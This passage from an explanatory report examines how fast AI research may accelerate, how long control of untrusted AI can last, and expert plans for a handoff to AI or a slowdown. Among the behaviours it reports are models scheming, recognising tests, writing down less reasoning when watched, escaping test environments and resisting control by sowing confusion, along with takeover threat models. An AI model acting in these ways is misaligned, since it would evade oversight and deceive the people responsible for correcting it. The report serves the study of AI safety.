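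METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI automates AI research. If ten years of progress at the 4.2-month rate took six months, AI would pass through the 16-fold window in under four weeks, leaving people hardly any time to set up control and use it.

### What could slow progress down

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and their experiments use computing power that a company could otherwise use for training or for customers. In July 2026, METR compared what people and AI agents could achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved cuts of about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000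 each, compared with about 4% for people at that price. The cost of human work is very uncertain and these models are older than Astra, but the results suggest that good AI coders are not necessarily efficient researchers.

The largest experiments also take a long time to run, and gw cites outside estimates that a company's biggest training runs usually last three to four months. By Amdahl's law, if half of today's research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can't go more than twice as fast, and the 16-fold window lasts at least eight months. To guarantee 12 months, waiting would have to take up about 70% of research time. So experiment delays could rule out the most extreme forecasts and still leave too little time for the safety work.

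METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though it is not confident because its view changed several times as it learned more. According to IT之家, most Claude models released in 2026 used fairly little computing power in training, so Anthropic's recent progress has not depended entirely on ever-larger training runs.

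Some of the recent speed may come from gains that companies can make only once. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, included the argument that developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. Once that spending caught up with pretraining, the earlier, slower trend would return, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Such a jump would make the window start sooner, but would shorten it only if the jump happened during the window. METR's measurements show Anthropic moving faster after October 2025, however, so progress did not slow on schedule.

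### How quickly trusted labour improves

So far, these calculations have treated the people and models doing the checking as fixed, but control lasts longer if they improve too. Suppose, for simplicity, that one measure covers both, and that the window lasts until the gap has grown 16-fold:

time for the gap to double = 1 / (1 / frontier doubling time − 1 / trusted doubling time)

| How often trusted labour doubles in ability | Window if the frontier doubles every 4.2 months | Window if it doubles every 2.1 months |
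| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 17 months | 8 months |
| Every 12 months | 26 months | 10 months |
| Every 8.4 months | 34 months | 11 months |
| Every 4.2 months | No limit | 17 months |

If trusted labour improves half as fast as the frontier did before METR's estimated speed-up, the window grows from 17 months to 34. But if the frontier then accelerates to the faster rate, the same improvement in trusted labour adds less than three months to the window.

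People are unlikely to double in ability every year, even with better tools. Trusted models could improve in larger steps if researchers found a way to show that a stronger one was not scheming. Moving from a model at GPT-4's level to one at o1's would make the trusted model's time horizon ten times as long. Frontier models would make the same gain in about 14 months if their time horizons doubled every 4.2 months, and in about seven if progress were twice as fast.

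Kaplan thinks developers can track specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, by making monitoring models stronger as the models they monitor improve. That could keep the capability gap small, but a monitor strong enough to keep up would probably be an untrusted model. Pachocki expects AI to help significantly with monitoring and alignment, but probably not fast enough for developers to fully use faster pretraining.

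Some checking also has to wait for people. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, which is longer than one doubling at the 4.2-month rate and more than two at double that rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, nearly four months later. At the doubled rate, the time horizon of the newest models would have almost quadrupled in that time, using up nearly half of a 16-fold window.

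## What experts propose to do before control fails

At Anthropic's faster pace, control might last less than a year, so a company needs a plan for what comes next before control fails. The main proposals differ in how much time they assume will be available. Nobody has tried any of them, so the plans and the probabilities attached to them are expert judgement.

### Handing over to the weakest AI that can do the job

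In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposes that a developer short of time deliberately stop checking its AI systems early. In this handoff, the systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the ability to correct the systems and would still settle long-run questions such as how Earth should be governed. But the company would no longer have control in this report's sense, so it would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be scheming. Greenblatt says that a rushed handoff poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better, and he recommends the handoff only to developers who can't buy more time.

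Greenblatt would hand over to an AI only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, and no more capable than top human experts except in speed. A weaker AI is less likely to scheme, and people can oversee its work more easily. Control is also more likely to hold until the handoff, and anyone who stole the AI could do less with it. He expects companies to be tempted to do the opposite, because handing over sounds more frightening than building a stronger AI and keeping people nominally in charge.

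A stronger AI would work faster after the handoff, perhaps at 500 times human speed instead of 20. Greenblatt thinks this hardly matters, because people will need at least a few months to prepare the handoff. Whether he is right depends on how much work remains. Two years' worth of human research would take five weeks at 20 times human speed and a day and a half at 500 times, so the preparation would take longer than the research at either speed. Fifty years' worth would take two and a half years at the lower speed and five weeks at the higher one. In that case, Greenblatt suggests, the first AI could decide for itself whether to hand over to a faster one, after thinking about it for what would be a very long time by human standards.

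The AI must not be scheming, and it must also be good at work that nobody can check, which is where slop is most likely. Greenblatt thinks the first AI can be imperfect if it is trustworthy and wise enough to make its successor more so, because mistakes should then shrink with each generation. He calls the set of AI systems for which this holds the "Basin of Good Deference". Johnston's model for EleutherAI describes a similar feedback loop in the opposite direction, in which uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

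He guesses that the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and about a month of lead time (how long the leading developer can wait before a rival forces it to act). That figure doesn't account for the chance of getting a good start, which is the hardest part. If that chance were 60%, the overall chance would be about 54%.

Greenblatt's post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, and with AI systems that behave differently because they recognise a test. Developers could then repeatedly test and improve an AI's judgement. They can't make that assumption at present. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

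The plan could also fail if no AI is both capable enough for a handoff and weak enough to control. There is little data for learning strategy and alignment, so the AI might need to learn as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that learned that efficiently might soon become far better than people at nearly everything, because it can train on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Greenblatt tentatively thinks a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning.

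### A century of thinking in three months

Simple arithmetic explains why anyone would consider giving up checks. Suppose a rival is three months from building an AI that can rapidly improve itself, and that dealing with this safely would take people 25 to 125 years of research and conceptual work:

speed-up needed = years of work / years available

To fit into three months, the work has to go 100 to 500 times as fast as it would with people alone. AI systems might manage this if nobody slowed them down. Each could think 50 times as fast as a person, 100,000 copies might get 10 to 20 times as much done as 1,000 staff, and working around the clock adds another factor of three. Together these give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times. Even if two thirds of the effort were wasted, the lower figure would still leave a speed-up of 500 times.

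Supervised AI might achieve only a tenfold speed-up, even with help from methods such as debate. To check conceptual work, people have to learn the new techniques and develop a feel for them, which can be nearly as hard as doing the work. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up is possible only if checking the work takes less than 1% as long as doing it.

| Speed-up | Time for 25 years of work | Time for 125 years of work |
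| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 30 | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| 100 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 | 18 days | 3 months |

In a 2024 example, Greenblatt and Shlegeris used a thirtyfold speed-up for AI under control. That may be reasonable for proofs and for experiments with clear results, but it looks optimistic for strategy, where people have to judge nearly everything themselves.

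The speed-up needed rises to between 150 and 750 times if the company spends one of its three months on further training and tests, and to between 300 and 1,500 times if it spends two. A company that falls behind may decide it needs a stronger AI, which takes still more time to build and is harder to trust.

All these inputs are guesses, and the workload matters most. If dealing with the rival took only two and a half years of human work, a tenfold speed-up would finish it in three months and the company could keep its checks. If the work took 25 years, the company would need about two and a half years of lead time to keep its checks at the same speed-up. So the argument for an early handoff depends on the work being large and the lead being short.

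### How the argument for an early handoff could fail

The argument assumes that a company is willing to slow down for safety, which few people take for granted. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI has also said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. But OpenAI's pause in training shows that companies do sometimes accept costly delays.

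Waiting three months before a handoff also leaves time for the rival to suffer a setback or a government to intervene. A company that hands over to a scheming AI in the first month loses those chances, so a catastrophe then is worse than the same catastrophe later. A company deciding when to hand over has to weigh that loss against the work an honest AI could do in the meantime.

Greenblatt may also be wrong that stronger models are more likely to scheme. Much bad behaviour seems to come from poorly designed training tasks and careless grading. If a larger model learned from fewer examples, people could choose and grade each one more carefully, and the model could end up better aligned.

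An AI can also pass every test for scheming because it has never thought hard about its own aims. Its aims might conflict with people's only when it pursues them much more effectively, or it might notice the conflict only after more reflection. Greenblatt's plan increases this risk because he wants developers to improve the AI's skill at messy conceptual work so that they can hand over at a lower level of general ability. That skill would also help the AI examine its aims. It could help company leaders or officials who wanted to seize power too, and checks on the AI offer little protection against people who can remove them.

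If a company trains its AI until a fixed date instead of stopping once the AI is good enough, better conceptual reasoning will only make the final system better at scheming, without leading to an earlier handoff.

### What a longer lead would buy

The need for speed falls if somebody can provide more time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation, Plan B on the American government and Plan C on a leading company that spends its own lead on safety. Multiplying each lead time by the speed-ups above gives a rough idea of how much work each plan allows:

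| Plan | Lead time | Human-equivalent work at a tenfold speed-up | At a hundredfold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| B | 1–3 years | 10–30 years | 100–300 years |
| C | 2–9 months | 1.7–7.5 years | 17–75 years |

If the work takes 25 to 125 years, Plan A could cover most of that range with people still checking. Plan B could do so only near its upper limit. Plan C couldn't do so at all, so it aims for a rapid handoff that Greenblatt expects to be "janky". In Plan D, a small team inside a company has a limited share of the computing power and no lead it can use, and Plan E assumes even less political will. The table overstates what Plan A could cover, because AI wouldn't provide the full speed-up from the first day.

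### AI 2040 and its critics

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, published in July 2026. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, it recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't stop superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

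The two governments would verify each other's compliance and ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at closer to its historical pace. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train the strongest models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects even this slower path to transform the world, and told 80,000 Hours that the world economy could still double every year.

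In the scenario, most of the remaining progress comes from more computing power, while the treaty holds back improvements in algorithms. Critics have focused on the algorithms. One worries that researchers will publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would not prevent this. He would make it a crime to spread such ideas. Kokotajlo's side replied that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

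Secrecy could also undermine the treaty. If only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could run a hidden superintelligence without the other finding out, and the agreement would hold only if both were too frightened to try. One contributor to the project would instead let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of computing power, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Others prefer Plan S, the scenario's name for a halt of more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project accepts that Plan S might be better than its own plan.

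A longer delay wouldn't remove the need for a handoff. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that by the end of that scenario, people should mostly be handing over to AI systems. He agreed that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophical questions, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Plan A adds years of checking before anyone has to rely on the AI's judgement.

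### Where the roadmap would pause

An alignment roadmap published alongside *AI 2040* covers a harsher case, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and there is no treaty. The roadmap draws on Greenblatt's work and has four phases. First, the company prepares until AI makes research labour about three times as productive. Second, it uses control to get as much safety work as it can from increasingly capable models. Third, once its models have enough general ability for a handoff, it stops building stronger AI and uses most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy. Finally, it hands over to the AI, leaving some of the lead for the AI to use.

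The company waits until that point to pause because a month of safety work achieves more with more capable AI. It doesn't wait longer because control is supposed to keep the risk of takeover relatively low up to the handoff threshold, after which the risk is expected to rise. Stronger AI would also add little if the work already has to wait for people to understand it. Meanwhile, control has to prevent a catastrophe and keep the AI's work usable. Some of that work would go toward gaining more time, for example by improving the technology that lets countries verify an agreement.

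Pausing at the handoff threshold only works if control lasts until then. Suppose that, on the illustrative scale, AI becomes transformatively useful at 120, a handoff becomes possible at 130, and control fails at 140. A company that intends to pause at 130 has a margin of 10 points. If AI advances 10 points a month, the company must recognise the threshold and stop within a month of reaching it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report took longer than that to appear. If a handoff becomes possible only at 145, the company can't reach the threshold under control. Under the roadmap, it would then accept some risk of losing control earlier to leave more time to prepare the handoff, though pausing before control fails is another option.

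The roadmap allows for exceptions. A company can pause earlier if it has a large lead, or if its main rival advances mostly by stealing its models, because slowing down would then slow the rival too. A company might go further before pausing if it could still control stronger models and those models did much more useful safety work. The roadmap also includes dropping out of the race and giving away the resulting safety research, which it describes as politically unlikely.

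Even if a company follows the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. The roadmap's creators expect real companies to do worse. They expect companies to build past the thresholds until people can no longer follow events, so the handoff to AI happens without anyone deciding on it.

### Why rivals might agree to wait

These plans require someone to hold back while others could race. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, argues that this situation may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Many people instead think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

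In his example, a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Let extinction be worth 0 to that country, a world it leads 100 and a world its rival leads *v*. A world in which neither rushed is worth something in between, say the average of the two:

- **If the rival rushes,** rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and waiting is worth 0.4 × *v*, which is at most 40.
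- **If the rival waits,** rushing is still worth 50, but waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 + *v*) / 2.

The country should therefore race if its rival does. If the rival waits, the country should wait too, unless *v* is below about 11, which would mean it considers a world led by its rival almost as bad as extinction. But Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will use very different numbers, and may race whatever anyone else does.

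A developer can also hold back on its own, either by using up its lead, as in Plan C, or by stopping even if that means falling behind. Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is more promising, and that governments should at least "build the brakes" so they can slow AI down if evidence of danger grows. He is more worried about international limits, because a body strong enough to enforce them might concentrate power dangerously, and badly designed limits could give authoritarian countries an advantage. He rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for a slowdown. A slowdown helps only if someone uses the extra time, and a total ban on AI research could also stop the alignment research that the delay is meant to allow.

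### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano doubts that a developer will be able to stop at the right moment. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful one within six to twelve months. He wants developers to slow down "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Under his proposal, they would keep the AI that already exists but not train bigger and smarter models.

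Part of his reasoning is that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, leaving little time to build institutions after warning signs appear. An AI resisting control could also set people against one another, for instance by making it unclear whether a government was stopping a dangerous system or abusing its power. Like de Zoete and Burnikell, he expects people will have to rely on AI to review AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

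Christiano also worries about theft. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there was a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. A rival would then have the same AI and perhaps less caution, so waiting would become too risky for the company. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Plan C also depends on this protection, because a theft could erase a company's lead in a day.

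Christiano doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Patel summarises the hope as AI systems working out the solution during the intelligence explosion. That is close to Greenblatt's hope for the period after a handoff, but Christiano concludes that people should delay the explosion.

Christiano argues that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but with a much more capable AI, could be hard to recover from. Not everyone who shares his concern accepts every step of his argument. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz says many people's views probably depend on whether recovery would be that hard, and lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might reach its target score and stop seeking further control, or people might notice before the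 damage became permanent.

### Irving's missing evidence

Five months earlier, Irving had also called for a slowdown, but mainly because evidence about superhuman AI was missing. He told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level and distrusts predictions that good behaviour will continue past that point.

He gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and this worked fairly well. After they trained it to write poetry, it still did fairly well on questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The team could notice this and retrain the model. A serious failure in a superintelligence might leave no chance to retrain it, whereas a failed attempt to make AI more capable just produces a weak model, and developers can try again.

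Irving thinks a slowdown could begin without a treaty. Any government can work on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons on its own. Governments could also arrange a pause of a few months just before companies train an especially dangerous model. During the pause, companies could use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower, which they would never choose in a race. A treaty for a longer slowdown is the most ambitious option. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company and government leaders might be enough to slow AI down, and that the economy would keep growing for years as people learned to use existing models.

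### How far the estimates agree

The probabilities behind these plans describe different events over different periods:

| Source | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover with the most political will | 7% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover with the least political will | 75% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
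| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Loss of control if the present race continues | Over 50% |

None of these figures comes from a tested model. Christiano said that any number is a subjective opinion (Christiano and Wiblin). Greenblatt's two figures are most useful when compared, because they suggest that political will could change the risk about tenfold. He gave them before most of the acceleration of 2026.

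Christiano seems to have become more pessimistic during the autumn, but perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) sets his September estimates beside his November warnings. A 4% risk was already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The clearest change is in his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration, which rose from about 50% in September to about two thirds in November. He cited AI's advances in mathematics and computer science, and METR's findings at Anthropic. He also told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

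A later guess is that roughly a third of the risk comes from AI systems that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete, which is the risk control addresses most directly. If the same share applied to all of Greenblatt's scenarios, perfect control would cut the 75% risk to 50% and the 7% risk to just under 5%. Most of the risk would remain, though control could also reduce it indirectly by protecting the research done to prepare for the handoff.

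Experts also disagree about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, the year Plan A would allow superintelligence. If Erdil is right, the treaty might delay AI much less than Kokotajlo expects. Both agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

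### Where the plans conflict

Greenblatt's handoff and the roadmap both require companies to keep building until an AI can take over safety research. Christiano would have them stop before that. The disagreement is partly about whether a company can recognise the right threshold, keep its models secure and stop there even with rivals close behind. If it can, stopping now gives up help from more capable AI, but otherwise a company that plans to pause later may never pause. One objection raised in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil is that a pause now would come before people understand what is at stake and could waste political support that a later pause would need.

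Irving's concern raises a different problem for a handoff. An early handoff stays near the available evidence, because an AI at the level of top human experts is close to the systems researchers can study today. But that AI would then build superhuman successors, and people would be relying on it to get past a phase shift about which they have no evidence themselves.

The plans also differ on secrecy. Christiano wants companies to protect their research, while Plan A would have them publish nearly all of it. Under a verified treaty, publication would let outside researchers find mistakes and let each country see what the other was doing, but without a treaty it would help any developer that had not agreed to slow down.
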